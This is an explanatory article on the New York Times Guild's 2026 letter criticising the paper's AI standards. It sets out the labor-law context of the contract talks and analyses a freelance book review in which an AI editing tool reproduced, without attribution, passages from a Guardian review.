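# The New York Times Guild's 2026 letter calling the paper's AI policies "woefully inadequate"

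## The Times, its newsroom union and the contract that expired in February 2026

On 7 April 2026 the leaders of the AI subcommittee of the Times Guild, the union of journalists and other staff at *The New York Times*, wrote to the newspaper's publisher, its chief executive and four senior editors. They called the paper's standards for using artificial intelligence "woefully inadequate". A book review prompted the letter. Its freelance author had used an AI tool, and the published text repeated phrases from a review of the same book in *The Guardian*.

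The letter's three signers were games desk editor Isaac Aronow, Parker Richards and Lydia DePillis, according to TheWrap's *New York Times Guild Slams Paper's AI Policies as 'Woefully Inadequate'*. They wrote it during contract talks in which AI was one of several sticking points, as Axios reported in *NYT union tells management its AI standards are "woefully inadequate"*. The letter was both a complaint about journalism and a move in a negotiation. Marc Lacey, a managing editor who represents management (the publisher, executives and senior editors in their role as employer) in the talks, wrote to staff the same day. He agreed that the paper needed strong AI standards, but said the conflict was over "whether we write AI restrictions and prohibitions into a contract lasting several years".

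That disagreement is hard to follow without some labor law, and without knowing who belongs to the union.

### Who belongs to the Times Guild, and who does not

The Guild's roughly 1,500 members include journalists, advertising sales staff, information technology workers, security guards and the people who run the company's event venue, according to NewsGuild's *New York Times Guild wins groundbreaking contract agreement*. Legally, the Guild is a bargaining unit, a defined group of employees for whom a union, in this case the NewsGuild of New York, negotiates one contract. It is that union's largest unit. The Times's news staff voted for the Guild in 1941, by 295 votes to 202 for a rival union, according to the NewsGuild of New York's *The Guild at The New York Times*.

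The Times Tech Guild is a separate unit of the same union and represents the engineers, designers, analysts and managers who build the paper's websites and apps. They voted 404 to 88 for the union in a count in March 2022, according to *The New York Times Company* (2021), a case record from the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labor law for most private employers. The tech workers struck for a week in November 2024 and ratified their first contract that December, according to the Tech Guild's *Let's build the future of journalism together*. The two units have separate contracts with different AI terms. The Tech Guild's contract already has a clause on generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or sound on request), and management has offered the Times Guild similar language.

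Freelancers do not belong to the Times Guild. A group of Times freelancers who joined the staff's one-day walkout in December 2022 explained in The Nation's *We're Freelancers, but We're Striking in Solidarity with New York Times Employees* that they "aren't members of the New York Times Guild". Independent contractors also fall outside the National Labor Relations Act, which gives private-sector employees their right to bargain, as the NLRB notes in *Are You Covered?*. The contract therefore did not cover the freelance critic whose review set off the letter, so he could not have brought a complaint under it, and nothing the Guild negotiates would bind him personally.

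A staff contract can still affect freelance copy, because it binds the employer, and an employer can promise its staff something about outsiders. The freelancers in The Nation cite VICE, where staff won a contract under which freelancers were paid sooner. An AI clause could work the same way. If the Times promised the Guild that it would tell readers about AI use in everything it publishes, a freelance critic would still have no obligation to the Guild, but the Times would have to find out whether he had used AI in his review.

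### A guideline and a contract term

A collective agreement is a contract between an employer and a union that sets pay and working conditions for a fixed period, often three years. Both sides must bargain over it in good faith, but neither has to concede anything, according to the NLRB's *Employer/Union Rights and Obligations*. They must bargain over wages, hours and other working conditions, but for some managerial decisions the employer has to bargain only over the effects on staff.

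Whether the law requires management to bargain over a given AI rule is debatable. A limit on the use of AI in performance reviews looks like an ordinary working condition, while a rule about what to tell readers is closer to the editorial decisions that publishers regard as theirs alone. In practice, management has traded proposals on AI with the Guild, whatever position it might take on its legal duty to do so.

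Guidelines are rules that management alone writes and can change. Suppose the Times has a rule that it tells readers whenever an AI tool has written part of an article, and an editor has a chatbot write the summary at the top of a reporter's article, then publishes it under the reporter's name without telling readers.

If the rule is a guideline, the reporter can complain to her editor and then to more senior editors, but to nobody beyond them. The senior editors decide whether a summary counts as "part of an article". They may add a notice and reprimand the editor, or they may decide that summaries don't count and reword the guideline the following week to explicitly exclude them.

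If the same sentence is a term of the contract, she can ask the Guild to file a grievance, which is a formal complaint that the employer has broken the agreement. Union and management meet to try to settle it, usually in more than one step. If they fail, the Guild can take it to arbitration, a hearing before a neutral person whose decision normally binds both sides. The arbitrator, rather than the editors, then decides what "part of an article" means. Management also cannot reword the sentence before the contract ends unless the Guild agrees.

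Suppose that a year later every word processor rewrites a few phrases unasked. Read literally, the clause would require an AI notice on nearly every article. Readers would learn nothing from it, and the Times could not drop the clause without the Guild's consent. This is roughly why Lacey prefers guidelines. The Guild worries that management could change guidelines on its own. Aronow told an interviewer for NewsGuild's *Inside AI negotiations at The New York Times* in March 2026 that management says it will not publish text written by AI, "but they could change their minds at any moment".

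The Times and its newsroom union have long disagreed over who has the final say. According to the NewsGuild of New York, the publisher Arthur Hays Sulzberger rejected the union's proposal for a grievance committee in the 1930s as "impossible for us to accept". He also thought it unnecessary, since workers could always appeal to him.

Unlike a grievance, an unfair labor practice charge goes to the NLRB and alleges that an employer or a union has broken labor law, whether or not anyone has broken the contract. An employer may not withhold information that a union needs to do its job, according to the NLRB's guidance *Bargaining in good faith with employees' union representative*. If the Guild, while preparing its grievance over the summary, asked for a list of other articles in which editors used the chatbot and management refused to supply one, the Guild could file a charge over the refusal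 alone. In May 2026 the union took similar legal action over three unanswered requests for information on how the Times uses AI, as it announced in *NewsGuild of NY, Tech Guild take legal action*.

The charge also gives unions some influence over guidelines. Employers must bargain before changing working conditions. If staff can lose their jobs for breaking an AI guideline, a union could argue that the guideline has become a working condition, and that management cannot tighten it alone. Such a case would concern the failure to bargain, and would not help readers who were never told that a chatbot wrote a summary.

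### What happens when a contract runs out

The Times Guild's contract expired on 28 February 2026, more than five weeks before the letter. Most of its terms stay in force while the two sides negotiate, and the employer may not change them on its own until there is a new agreement or an impasse, meaning a deadlock after good-faith bargaining. At an impasse, the employer may put its last offer into effect, including any AI clause it contained, although the union can dispute before the NLRB that the deadlock is real.

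Arbitration is the important exception. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Litton Financial Printing Div. v. NLRB* (1991). Litton, a company that printed checks in California, laid off 10 of the 42 workers at its plant in the late summer of 1980, nearly a year after its contract with their union had expired. Six of the ten were among the most senior workers, and the old contract favored seniority where ability was equal. The union filed grievances and wanted an arbitrator to hear them. The Court ruled that Litton did not have to arbitrate, because arbitration requires consent and Litton's consent had in general ended with the contract. A dispute that arises after a contract expires goes to arbitration only if it involves events from before the expiration, a right that workers had already earned, or a right that the contract itself extends beyond its end. The labor board still required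 Litton to discuss the grievances with the union. Promises not to strike also generally lapse when a contract expires.

So a union between contracts keeps most of its terms and regains the freedom to strike, but loses much of its power to have an outside party enforce those terms. The Guild had less to lose on AI, because the old contract had no AI section and the union was still trying to add one. Aronow said in the NewsGuild interview that the old contract did have strong language on automation and subcontracting, which he expects to protect members if the company tries to replace them with software. Management's guidelines were the main rules on how journalists may use AI and what readers should be told about it.

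The gaps between contracts can be long. The contract before this one expired in March 2021, and the two sides didn't reach a deal on its successor until May 2023, when ChatGPT was about six months old. Because of that gap, accounts of the successor's length differ. NewsGuild called it a five-year contract, counting from the old one's expiry, and Axios called it a three-year one, which is about how long it ran after the deal. Management can argue that anyone writing detailed AI rules in the spring of 2023 to last until 2026 would have done badly. The Guild can answer that its members then worked for almost three years under a contract with no section on AI, just as the tools were arriving in the newsroom.

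### The talks of 2026

During negotiations for that contract, more than 1,000 employees stopped work for 24 hours on 8 December 2022 over pay, remote work and a performance review system that the union considered racially biased (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2022). Management tried to start earlier the next time and made its first proposal in October 2025. The Guild responded in January 2026, when bargaining began in earnest, but the two sides were still far apart when the contract expired at the end of February. In *After Nearly Three Months Since Their Last Contract Expired*, Labrie (2026) reported that more than 100 employees rallied outside the headquarters in late May. There was still no new contract on 17 September, when members protesting over health care costs and AI handed fliers to guests at the paper's 175th anniversary gala, as Katz (2026) described in *New York Times Staffers Protest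 175th Anniversary Gala*.

The Guild went into the talks with five priorities: raises that keep up with the cost of living, a guaranteed right to work partly from home, affordable health care (including more money for a health-care fund), limits on AI, and keeping union work in the union. On the last of these, the Guild says that the company wrongly leaves more than 50 jobs out of the bargaining unit, according to Fox Business' *NewsGuild battles New York Times over hybrid work*. The Guild also wants to bring in the editorial staff of The Athletic, the sports publication that the Times owns. The NewsGuild of New York petitioned for this in January 2025. The case, which the NLRB lists as *The New York Times Company* (2025), concerns about 200 employees.

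Aronow describes AI and this fifth demand as "interlinked". A company can move work away from union members by giving it to people outside the unit or to a program, and a rule against either protects jobs. Such a rule has little bearing on whether a published review is honest, which was the subject of the letter. The Guild's AI demands mix concerns about jobs with concerns about honesty.

### AI-generated and AI-assisted text

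Much of the argument depends on what people mean when they say a journalist "used AI". Text is AI-generated if the tool chose the words, and AI-assisted if a person chose the words and used a tool for something else, such as finding ideas, searching documents or checking a draft.

The Times does a good deal of AI-assisted work, and its union does not object to all of it. Aronow gave several examples with evident approval. Colleagues had used satellite images and machine learning, software that learns to recognize patterns from data, to compare the reported locations of ships evading sanctions with their actual locations. Others had estimated the size of bombs dropped on Gaza from pictures of the craters. A search tool helps reporters search the files on the financier Jeffrey Epstein. Aronow said of AI-generated text, "We're not generating text and putting it on the website yet."

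A paragraph worded by a chatbot is still AI-generated after an editor reads and approves it, although that review counts as human oversight. AI-assisted work can also contain errors from the tool, as when a reporter writes a sentence herself but includes a false fact from a chatbot.

The labels also fit passages better than whole articles. A critic may write most of a review himself and take three sentences from an AI tool. The Guild's letter referred to "A.I.-generated work", while Axios wrote that a journalist had used AI "to help write" his review. Both could describe the same review, depending on which sentences are meant.

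## The book review that repeated passages from The Guardian

The disputed sentences come near the end of a review of *Watching Over Her*, a novel by the French writer Jean-Baptiste Andrea. Its narrator, Mimo Vitaliani, is a dying sculptor who looks back on his life and on the rise of fascism in Italy. The French original won the Prix Goncourt in 2023, and Frank Wynne's English translation came out in August 2025, according to Wills's review for the Historical Novel Society. The US edition followed on 6 January 2026, according to NetGalley, so British papers could review the translation for nearly five months before it went on sale in the United States.

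### From Kent's review to the editors' note

Christobel Kent reviewed the novel for The Guardian that August. The Times assigned its review to Alex Preston, an English novelist and critic who had written for The Guardian and also works for the investment firm Man Group. The Times commissioned 1,000 words, according to an essay in the British magazine UnHerd. Preston's review ran on 6 January, the day the US edition came out.

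Late in March a reader told the Times that Preston's review resembled Kent's. The paper questioned Preston, who admitted using an AI tool, and it told The Guardian about the similarities. On 30 March editors added a note to the review with a link to Kent's, and a spokesperson said that Preston would no longer write for the Times. TheWrap broke the story the same day in *New York Times Cuts Ties With Book Review Writer Over AI Use*, which members of the Guild's AI subcommittee cited in their letter eight days later.

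*New York Times reportedly published book review of "Watching Over Her"* (2026), a post on the AI and copyright blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, reprinted the whole editors' note. Preston had told the editors that the AI tool "incorporated material from the Guardian review into his draft", and that he had failed to spot and remove it. The editors wrote that he had clearly broken the paper's standards by relying on AI and by using another critic's work without credit. They added that he denied using AI in his previous Times reviews, and that they had found "no issues" in those.

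### What the two reviews share

Landymore, in *NYT Cuts Ties With Writer as Scrutiny of AI Content Grows*, printed the two critics' descriptions of the minor characters together. FlowingData, a blog about data and charts, quoted the closing judgments from Emma Loffhagen's news report in The Guardian. Three of the matches are:

| Kent, The Guardian, August 2025 | Preston, the Times, January 2026 |
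|---|---|
| "the lazy Machiavellian Stefano" | "the lazy, Machiavellian Stefano" |
| "speaking in tongues and dressing up in ragtag begged-and-borrowed uniforms" | "speaks in tongues and dresses in scavenged uniforms" |
| "a country of contradictions, battered, war-torn, divided, misguided and miraculous" | "a country of contradictions: battered, divided, misguided and miraculous" |

The phrase about Stefano is copied word for word, with a comma added, and is part of a longer match. Kent wrote "smaller characters" and Preston wrote "secondary characters", but the six words before that adjective and the seven words after it are the same in both reviews. Two critics are unlikely to have written such similar sentences independently, even if both found Stefano lazy.

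The line about the uniforms is a close paraphrase. Vittorio's twin brother, who wears them, is Andrea's invention, and any reviewer may report that he speaks in tongues. But Preston's review took Kent's choice of details, their order and the word "otherworldly", which both reviews apply to the twin. It also introduces Vittorio as Mimo's childhood friend and fellow craftsman, where Kent calls him only "hardworking". So Kent's sentence was partly rewritten and combined with material from elsewhere, perhaps from Preston's own draft.

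The closing judgment is the most serious of the three for a critic. Plot details come from the novel, but this was Kent's opinion of the whole book, and the Times printed it as Preston's. Kent called the novel "a song of love" to Italy, and Preston called it "a love song". Preston's review repeats four of Kent's five adjectives in the same order, and both reviews go on to describe an Italy where life is performance and circuses appear on wasteland.

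The copying does not seem to have gone much further. In what it described as a quick comparison, the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World found the copying concentrated in Preston's second-to-last paragraph, which draws on the last paragraph of Kent's review, with perhaps a couple of shared words elsewhere. That finding fits the published excerpts better than the statement in *A New York Times critic used AI to write his review* (Kavanagh, 2026) that Preston's piece drew "full paragraphs" from The Guardian. The comparison can't show how much of the review the tool wrote, since a tool can also produce sentences that match no existing text.

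### What Preston admitted

Preston told The Guardian in a statement that he had used an AI tool "on a draft review I had written" and had missed the overlapping language that it "dropped in". He apologized to Kent and to both newspapers, Schaub reported for Kirkus Reviews. He described the software to TheWrap as an "A.I. editing tool" and said he had not used AI on his books or other published pieces.

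Preston gave his fullest account to Sam Leith, literary editor of *The Spectator*, who published it with his permission in *Why LLMs Ruin Everything*. Preston said his draft was too short and he was "rushing badly and drowning slightly", so he asked the tool to "expand and smooth" it, with instructions about American spelling and the Times's house style, which he said he always gets wrong. He said he then looked at how the tool had tidied up the end of the review, but didn't realize it had brought in Kent's language. He called the use of AI improper but objected to the idea that a machine ghostwrote the piece, which he said was his own "in the vast majority of its substance".

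These versions agree with one another, but "editing" understates what Preston described to Leith. A tool that lengthens a short review has to add sentences, which goes beyond changing "colour" to "color". So even by Preston's own account, AI wrote part of the published review, though he may have written most of it. He also saw the new ending before he filed. If he never read Kent's review, he could not have recognized her phrases, but he could have noticed a verdict on the novel that he had not written.

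Leith briefly wondered whether the AI tool was a cover story for ordinary plagiarism. He rejected the idea, reasoning that nobody sane would copy The Guardian in the Times and expect to get away with it. Leith told his readers that he is a friendly acquaintance of Preston's and has commissioned work from him. Leith's argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since writers have been caught copying from prominent places before. Preston's confession also did him little good, because the Times treated the AI use as a fault in itself, and this supports his account.

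Preston's draft from before he used the tool, or a log of the session, would settle most of this, but neither is public. He has not publicly named the tool or given the exact wording of his request. UnHerd's essay says he used ChatGPT but gives no source.

### How Kent's sentences could have reached the draft

If Preston's account is true, there are two ways in which the tool could have produced Kent's words.

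One is retrieval, since many chatbots can search the web while preparing an answer. The software adds text from some of the pages it finds to the model's input, alongside the user's draft and instructions, and the model generates its answer from all of it. Phrases from those pages can easily turn up in the answer, word for word or lightly reworded, and if the user asked for a finished review, the text may not show where they came from.

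The other is memorization. A language model learns from a huge amount of text by adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the next word well. It mostly retains general patterns, but it can also reproduce some passages nearly word for word without looking up the source. This happens mainly with text that appears many times in the training data, such as a famous speech or poem.

The dates favor retrieval over memorization. Kent's review was less than five months old when Preston's appeared, and Leith notes that critics usually file a few weeks before publication. Developers generally stop collecting training text some months before they release a model, so Preston's tool would have needed unusually recent training data to have memorized the review. It would also have had to retain a newspaper review that probably existed in few copies. Retrieval required only that the review be online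 and that the tool have web access. The Decoder's *The New York Times drops freelancer whose AI tool copied* states as fact that the tool went online and took the passages. This is probably right, but it is an inference from the similarity of the sentences, which memorization could also explain.

If the tool was ChatGPT, Kent's review may have been especially easy to reach. In February 2025, OpenAI announced a partnership with The Guardian's owner that gave ChatGPT's users access to the paper's journalism, and promised attribution and links (OpenAI, 2025). Preston has not mentioned a link, and it is unclear whether one would appear when a chatbot works an article into someone else's draft.

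Preston's request made copying more likely than he seems to have understood. A commenter on Leith's essay pointed out that a chatbot cannot read a new novel, so when asked to extend a review of one, it draws on what other critics have said. It could also pad the draft with generalities or make something up. Leith thinks chatbots will usually be poor at this kind of cheating, because few reviews of a book exist when most critics file. He suspects Kent's lines came through "nearly undigested" because the tool had few reviews to blend. This book was a partial exception because its American edition came late, and the translation had been out in Britain for months when Preston was writing.

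### Two faults, and whether either was enough

The editors cited reliance on AI and unattributed copying in the same sentence and called the combination a violation. The Times's spokesperson also grouped the two together and said the standard applied to both staff and freelancers. Neither the editors nor the spokesperson made clear whether one fault alone would have ended Preston's work for the paper.

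The New York Times treated plagiarism as an offense long before chatbots. The 2004 edition of its handbook, *Ethical Journalism*, says that staff members who plagiarize "betray our fundamental pact with our readers", and it holds freelancers to the same guidelines on Times assignments. It condemns false information only when a writer supplies it "knowingly or recklessly", but attaches no such condition to plagiarism. It doesn't define plagiarism, so Preston could have argued that the word excludes accidental copying. But a critic who had typed Kent's paragraph into his own review in 2005 would plainly have broken the rule.

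Under the policy for freelancers that the Times restated in May 2026, using the tool to lengthen the draft would have been a breach even if the added sentences had matched no one else's. The policy bars freelancers from using generative AI to "create, draft, guide, clean up, edit, improve, or rephrase" their writing, as Dupré reports in *New York Times Issues Stern Warning to Its Freelance Writers*. The standards editor called her May email a "periodic reminder", according to the full text in Pugliese's *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers on use of A.I*, so the policy was not brand new. Neither Dupré nor Pugliese reports when the Times adopted it.

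The policy's date matters to the argument over whether the paper's rules were unclear or merely broken. If the policy applied when Preston filed, he broke an explicit ban, and the case is poor evidence that the rules were vague. If the Times adopted it later, he had the paper's more general public principles to follow. According to TheWrap's summary, these allowed some use of generative AI if journalists vetted the work and the paper told readers how it had used AI. Preston would have fallen short of those too, because nobody told readers about the AI use until March.

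Preston's use of AI would very likely have gone unnoticed if his review had not copied from The Guardian's. The reader who wrote to the Times had recognized The Guardian's review, and Preston told the paper about the tool only when it questioned him. Kavanagh says that Preston's apology to The Guardian focuses on the overlapping language and implies that removing it would have made everything fine. A ban on AI for freelancers depends heavily on what they choose to tell their editors.

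The Times could drop Preston just by not commissioning him again, but a staff critic who lost a job over the same review could have asked the Guild to file a grievance, because the paper's handbook made staff discipline subject to any collective agreement.

### Why it took almost three months

Preston missed the repeated passages in his own reading of the review, and the Times's editors then missed them too. The Times did not say in its editors' note or its spokesperson's statement to TheWrap how it checked the review before publication, or whether it used software to look for copied text.

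The paragraph would not have looked wrong to an editor, because it read well and a professional critic had written much of it. Plagiarism software might have caught it, but programs that look for long identical strings could have missed it, because the published excerpts share no more than seven words in a row. A web search for the phrase about Stefano would probably have turned up Kent's review, but editors seldom search for a phrase they have no reason to doubt.

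That left it to readers to notice the match, and one of them had to read both reviews and remember the wording of one while reading the other. The reviews had appeared nearly five months apart, on different sides of the Atlantic. This is probably the main reason 83 days passed between publication and the editors' note, although the Times has not offered an explanation. Once the reader wrote in, the paper took days at most to publish the note.

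It is unclear how many earlier reviews the editors then went through. The Times's spokesperson told TheWrap that Preston had written six reviews between 2021 and 2026, which would leave five if that total includes the review of Andrea's novel. But Somers (2026), in *New York Times Book Review Cuts Ties With Freelancer Who Used AI*, counted six other pieces since 2021.

The editors did not explain in the note how they had checked Preston's earlier reviews. Comparing a review with other reviews of the same book can reveal copied passages, but not AI-generated sentences that copy nobody. "No issues" is therefore better evidence that Preston had not copied before than that he had not used AI before. The evidence that he had not used AI before is mainly his own denial, along with the fact that ChatGPT did not exist when he began writing for the paper.

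### What other critics made of it

The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World pointed out that the Times was in an awkward position, having published such a passage while suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. The blog called the passage plagiarized but left open whether it also infringed copyright.

Kavanagh, who also reviews books for The Guardian, thinks the copying is the lesser problem. She argues that a critic can perhaps get information from a machine, but the point of a review is one person's response to a book, which nobody else can supply. She compares the reader's trust in a critic to the French scholar Philippe Lejeune's "autobiographical pact", the reader's acceptance that a memoirist is telling the truth as he or she sees it. Readers of a review should likewise be able to assume that the judgment is the critic's own. She concludes that critics should be open with their readers about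 AI, and that Preston broke trust by keeping quiet.

Kavanagh's argument applies most strongly to the closing judgment. If Preston wrote most of the review himself, as he maintains, then most of its opinions are his and the pact holds for them. The judgment he passed off as his own came from Kent, who had read the novel, and the tool reproduced it without her name, so it wasn't exactly a machine's judgment. A chatbot's verdict based on no reading of the book would fit Kavanagh's objection better. It would also be much harder to catch, because there would be no earlier review for a reader to remember.

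UnHerd's essay blames reviewing itself, which it says now consists of summary, so much so that reviews often resemble press releases. This is partly persuasive, because ChatGPT Is Eating the World also found both reviews heavy on plot, and a tool can extend a plot summary without anyone noticing a change of voice. But the passages that exposed Preston were distinctive. Few people would describe Italy as "misguided and miraculous", and a reader who had seen the phrase in Kent's review in August could still recognize it in March.

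## The letter of 7 April 2026, charge by charge

Axios reported the letter on the day the Guild sent it. The Guild evidently wanted people outside the *Times* to know about it, because Aronow gave Axios an interview and the union later shared the text with the *Columbia Journalism Review*, according to CJR's *Fighting the Machine* (2026). No complete version seems to be public, so outsiders can judge the letter only by the passages reporters quoted or paraphrased.

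The letter went to publisher A.G. Sulzberger, chief executive Meredith Kopit Levien, executive editor Joe Kahn, opinion editor Katie Kingsbury, and managing editors Marc Lacey and Carolyn Ryan, who represent management in the contract talks. Aronow, Richards and DePillis signed as leaders of the Guild's AI subcommittee. Aronow also sits on the bargaining committee and had led an earlier stage of the campaign. According to NewsGuild, one morning in March hundreds of members scheduled emails to reach executives at the start of each minute, and his was the first.

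The signers began with the freelance critic's use of AI "and the resulting plagiarism". They then made several broader complaints, most of which have little to do with the book review.

### Unclear standards

The signers called the paper's public guidelines on AI "often unclear or open to interpretation", TheWrap reported. For example, they wrote, the company tells staff to use AI ethically, but staff are "given little guidance on what exactly that means".

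The word "substantial" comes from principles that the Times adopted in March 2024, which appear in InPublishing's *NYT issues guidance on its A.I. principles*. Under the heading "Transparently and ethically", the Times refers to its ethics handbook and promises to explain to readers how it limits the risks when it makes "substantial use" of generative AI, but it doesn't define "substantial". A reporter who has a chatbot shorten her article by a third could not tell from the principles whether she owes readers an explanation. The Guild's complaint is a fair description of the public document.

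Staff have had more guidance than that document. In February 2025 the Times gave them documents and videos on what to do and what to avoid, according to Semafor's *New York Times goes all-in on internal AI tools* (2025). In these, the paper barred staff from using AI to draft or significantly revise an article and warned them about entering confidential source material, according to eWeek's *The Gray Lady On the Cutting Edge*. It also suggested uses, such as brainstorming and writing news quizzes. "Significantly revise" is somewhat open to argument, but it is much more specific than "ethically". The signers do not mention this training in any of the published quotations. If they meant to include it, "little guidance" is an overstatement.

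The Guild could have found a better example in the news report it cited. A Times spokesperson told TheWrap that "reliance on A.I. and inclusion of unattributed work" was a serious violation for both staff and freelancers. Yet the Times encourages its staff to use AI. Aronow told NewsGuild that management was "pushing hard" for Glean, an AI assistant, and that staff use Google's Gemini "for a lot of stuff". A reporter who finds documents with Glean and asks Gemini for headline ideas is relying on AI in the ordinary sense. The spokesperson presumably meant something narrower, such as having a tool write an article, but a reporter who read the statement would have to guess which uses count as reliance.

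### The burden on writers and editors

The signers also complained that the guidelines put the burden on writers and editors instead of company leaders. TheWrap paraphrased this charge without quoting it, and the paraphrase could mean two things.

The charge could be about who answers for mistakes. Under the public principles, journalists are accountable for work done with AI, and editors must review it. This is normal in journalism. In a CJR article on AI guidelines, Laura Zelenko, who oversees editorial standards at Bloomberg News, listed among her newsroom's principles that "every journalist is responsible for every word they publish". A newspaper could hardly do otherwise, because an executive cannot check every sentence, and a reporter who didn't have to answer for a chatbot's errors would have less reason to look for them.

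The complaint is more persuasive if it is about who has to work out what the rules allow. Management chooses the tools, promotes them and writes the guidelines. If a guideline is vague and a reporter guesses wrong, she may face discipline, while the managers who left it vague do not. In the memo that the Times sent to freelancers in May 2026, for example, standards editor Susan Wessling wrote that the paper's written guidelines "cannot anticipate every situation" and told contributors to ask their editor if they had doubts, according to the text that Pugliese published. That is sensible advice, but it only helps contributors who realize they have something to ask about.

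Preston's case adds little to either version. He used an AI tool on his own draft, and nothing suggests that the Times supplied it or urged him to use one. The editors who handled his review might be a stronger example, because they were supposed to catch a problem that was nearly invisible on the page, and it is unclear what help the company gave them.

### Undisclosed AI

The signers said the Times tells its staff to be transparent about AI but "often fails to disclose" AI use in its own articles. TheWrap noted that the Guild did not specify which stories it meant.

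The lack of a named example is a serious gap, because "often" is a claim about frequency. Even one named article would have let readers check whether the Times had hidden something that mattered. The book review is not such an example, because the Times could not have told readers in January about AI use that it discovered in March.

The Guild may have had reasons for leaving out examples. Naming an article could have exposed a member who had used AI on it, and the union says management would not tell it how the company uses AI. The bargaining committee complained that managers had dismissed its questions, including those about existing and planned uses of AI, as "overly broad" and "not relevant", Fox Business reported. On 26 March, 12 days before the letter, the union sent the first of the unanswered requests that led to its legal action, according to the NewsGuild of New York.

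The signers must have known of some cases to write "often", so missing information would explain why they couldn't give a count but not why they gave no example.

The charge also depends on what kind of use the signers had in mind. In March, only weeks before the letter, Aronow had told NewsGuild that the Times was not yet putting AI-generated text on its website, so the charge is probably mainly about AI-assisted work, which covers a huge range. A reporter might find a letter in the Epstein files with the paper's AI search tool, read it herself and quote it accurately. Few readers would feel deceived if the article didn't mention the search. If the signers were counting cases like this, "often" is probably true, but the charge isn't very damaging. If they meant summaries or headlines that a tool had worded, the charge is much more serious, but it is harder to reconcile with Aronow's statement.

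### AI credited with people's work

In the same sentence, the signers accused the company of the reverse, writing that it had at times credited AI with "work that was in fact done by human Guild members". The published passages contain no example of this either.

The accusation is unusual, since critics usually suspect newspapers of hiding their use of AI. But a company could easily exaggerate AI's role without meaning to lie. For example, three journalists might spend a month labeling satellite images by hand before a program sorts the rest, and an executive might then tell a conference that AI found the craters. The journalists would have good reason to object, because readers might misjudge how reliable the finding was and managers might come to think they could do without the journalists.

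The Guild and the Times described the same work very differently in an earlier dispute over the art-production department. The Times wanted to cut 9 of the department's 16 jobs, and the Guild said that software called Claro would replace the people who prepared photographs for print, according to TheWrap's *New York Times Union Urges Management to Reconsider 9 Art Department Cuts*. A Times spokesman said the changes involved "industry-standard tools" and were unrelated to the paper's AI efforts. Claro's maker advertises the software's "Applied AI image intelligence", while the Guild stressed that a person oversaw the final product.

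The dispute is not evidence for the letter's charge, because the company was playing down AI in the art department and the letter accuses it of playing AI up. But the dispute does suggest why the charge needs an example. Without one, nobody outside the Times can tell whether the company made a false statement or the two sides disagreed over what to call AI.

### Readers' trust

The signers said that readers "lose trust in what we do" whenever AI-generated work appears in the paper, "intentionally or not". They stated this as fact, and the only support in the published passages is the book review.

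The review is a poor test of whether using AI reduces readers' trust, because it contained both AI-generated text and another critic's sentences. If some readers trusted the Times less afterward, they may have been reacting to the plagiarism, which would have been embarrassing even if Preston had typed out Kent's paragraph himself. A better test would be a case in which readers learned that an AI tool had written original, accurate text.

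"Intentionally or not" also covers two situations that readers may see differently. Preston concealed his use of AI from the paper, while a few months later the Times itself chose to show readers AI-generated text. *New York Times tests out AI-generated search summaries* (Tani, 2026) reported in August that the paper had quietly given a small share of visitors a new AI-powered search page. According to The Next Web's *The New York Times is testing AI summaries on readers*, this was the news operation's first test of AI-generated text that no Times journalist or editor had approved, and some of the paper's journalists were alarmed.

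The test came too late to count as evidence for the letter, but it bears out Aronow's warning that management could change its mind about publishing such text. It differs from the book review because someone who knows that a summary is AI-generated can decide how far to trust it, while Preston's readers thought they were getting a critic's opinion.

### Does the review show that the standards are inadequate?

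Axios summarized the letter as arguing that vague standards had led to editorial problems. Poynter, a journalism institute, likewise reported the union leaders' concern that the policies had led to errors like the review. Written out, the argument is roughly this:

1. The Times published a review that repeated another critic's words because its freelance author had used an AI tool.
2. The Times's AI standards are vague and leave too much to individual writers and editors.
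3. Better standards would probably have prevented the review or caught the problem before publication.
4. So the current standards are inadequate.

The Times accepts the first premise, and the second is partly true of the public principles. The signers did not state the third in the published passages, but their argument depends on it, because if no plausible standard would have made a difference, the review is not evidence for or against the standards.

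Management's best argument is that Preston simply broke a rule, since he never said he had misunderstood one. He told *The Guardian* that he had "made a serious mistake in using an AI tool", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *The New York Times Drops Freelancer After AI-Generated Book Review Copies Guardian*. On any reading of "ethically", a critic may not publish someone else's verdict on a novel as his own. Preston told Leith that he had been "rushing badly", which can lead people to break even clear rules.

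He was also a freelancer, while the signers were complaining about the guidance for employees. The Times told Harrison Dupré in May that its in-house journalists have separate AI guidelines, so the freelancer's mistake is weak evidence about the rules for employees. And one bad review among the thousands of articles the Times publishes each year would be a good record for almost any rule, although nobody knows how many similar cases have gone unnoticed.

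The best case for the Guild uses a broader meaning of "standards" that includes how a newspaper explains its rules and checks that people follow them. The Times relied on Preston to know the rules, follow them and admit it if he didn't. Its editors missed the copied passages, and the paper learned of them only in late March, from a reader who noticed the resemblance to Kent's review. Even a well-worded rule is inadequate if the newspaper can enforce it only when a reader happens to notice a violation.

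The Guild could also point out that in May the Times emailed every freelancer in its database about AI. The paper told Harrison Dupré that "we wanted to be clear about our policies". This is some evidence, though not strong evidence, that the Times thought its contributors needed a clearer explanation. The paper described the memo in its text as a periodic reminder, and sent it soon after a separate embarrassment over an invented quotation.

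Both cases are fairly convincing, because they are about different failures. The review is weak evidence that the rules were badly worded and much better evidence that the Times enforced them badly. It is hard to judge whether the paper also explained them badly, because neither Preston nor the Times has said what he was told about AI when he took the assignment. As far as is publicly known, the signers complained mostly about wording and disclosure. They hardly complained about enforcement, although that is the complaint the review supports most.

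The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Defining "substantial use" would help a conscientious reporter who is unsure what to tell readers, but it would have made no difference in Preston's case. It might have worked to ask every contributor, on filing, whether they had used an AI tool and what for. A determined cheat would lie, but Preston admitted using one once the paper questioned him, so there is a reasonable chance that he would have answered honestly in January too, or that expecting the question would have put him off using the tool.

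### Lacey's note of the same day

Lacey also wrote to staff on 7 April, saying both sides agreed that "having strong AI guidelines and standards" would protect the integrity of the paper's work and the trust of its readers. He thereby conceded that AI rules matter to journalism as well as to working conditions.

His note reads more like an update on the negotiations than an answer to the letter. He did not concede that the current rules are inadequate. In late February he and Ryan had described them to union members as "best-in-class", Axios reported. In the passages TheWrap quoted, he did not respond to the charges about disclosure or about crediting AI with people's work. He objected to writing AI restrictions into a contract that would last several years while the technology keeps changing. He also announced a tentative agreement on disability accommodations, which the company had previously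 tried to tie to its AI proposal.

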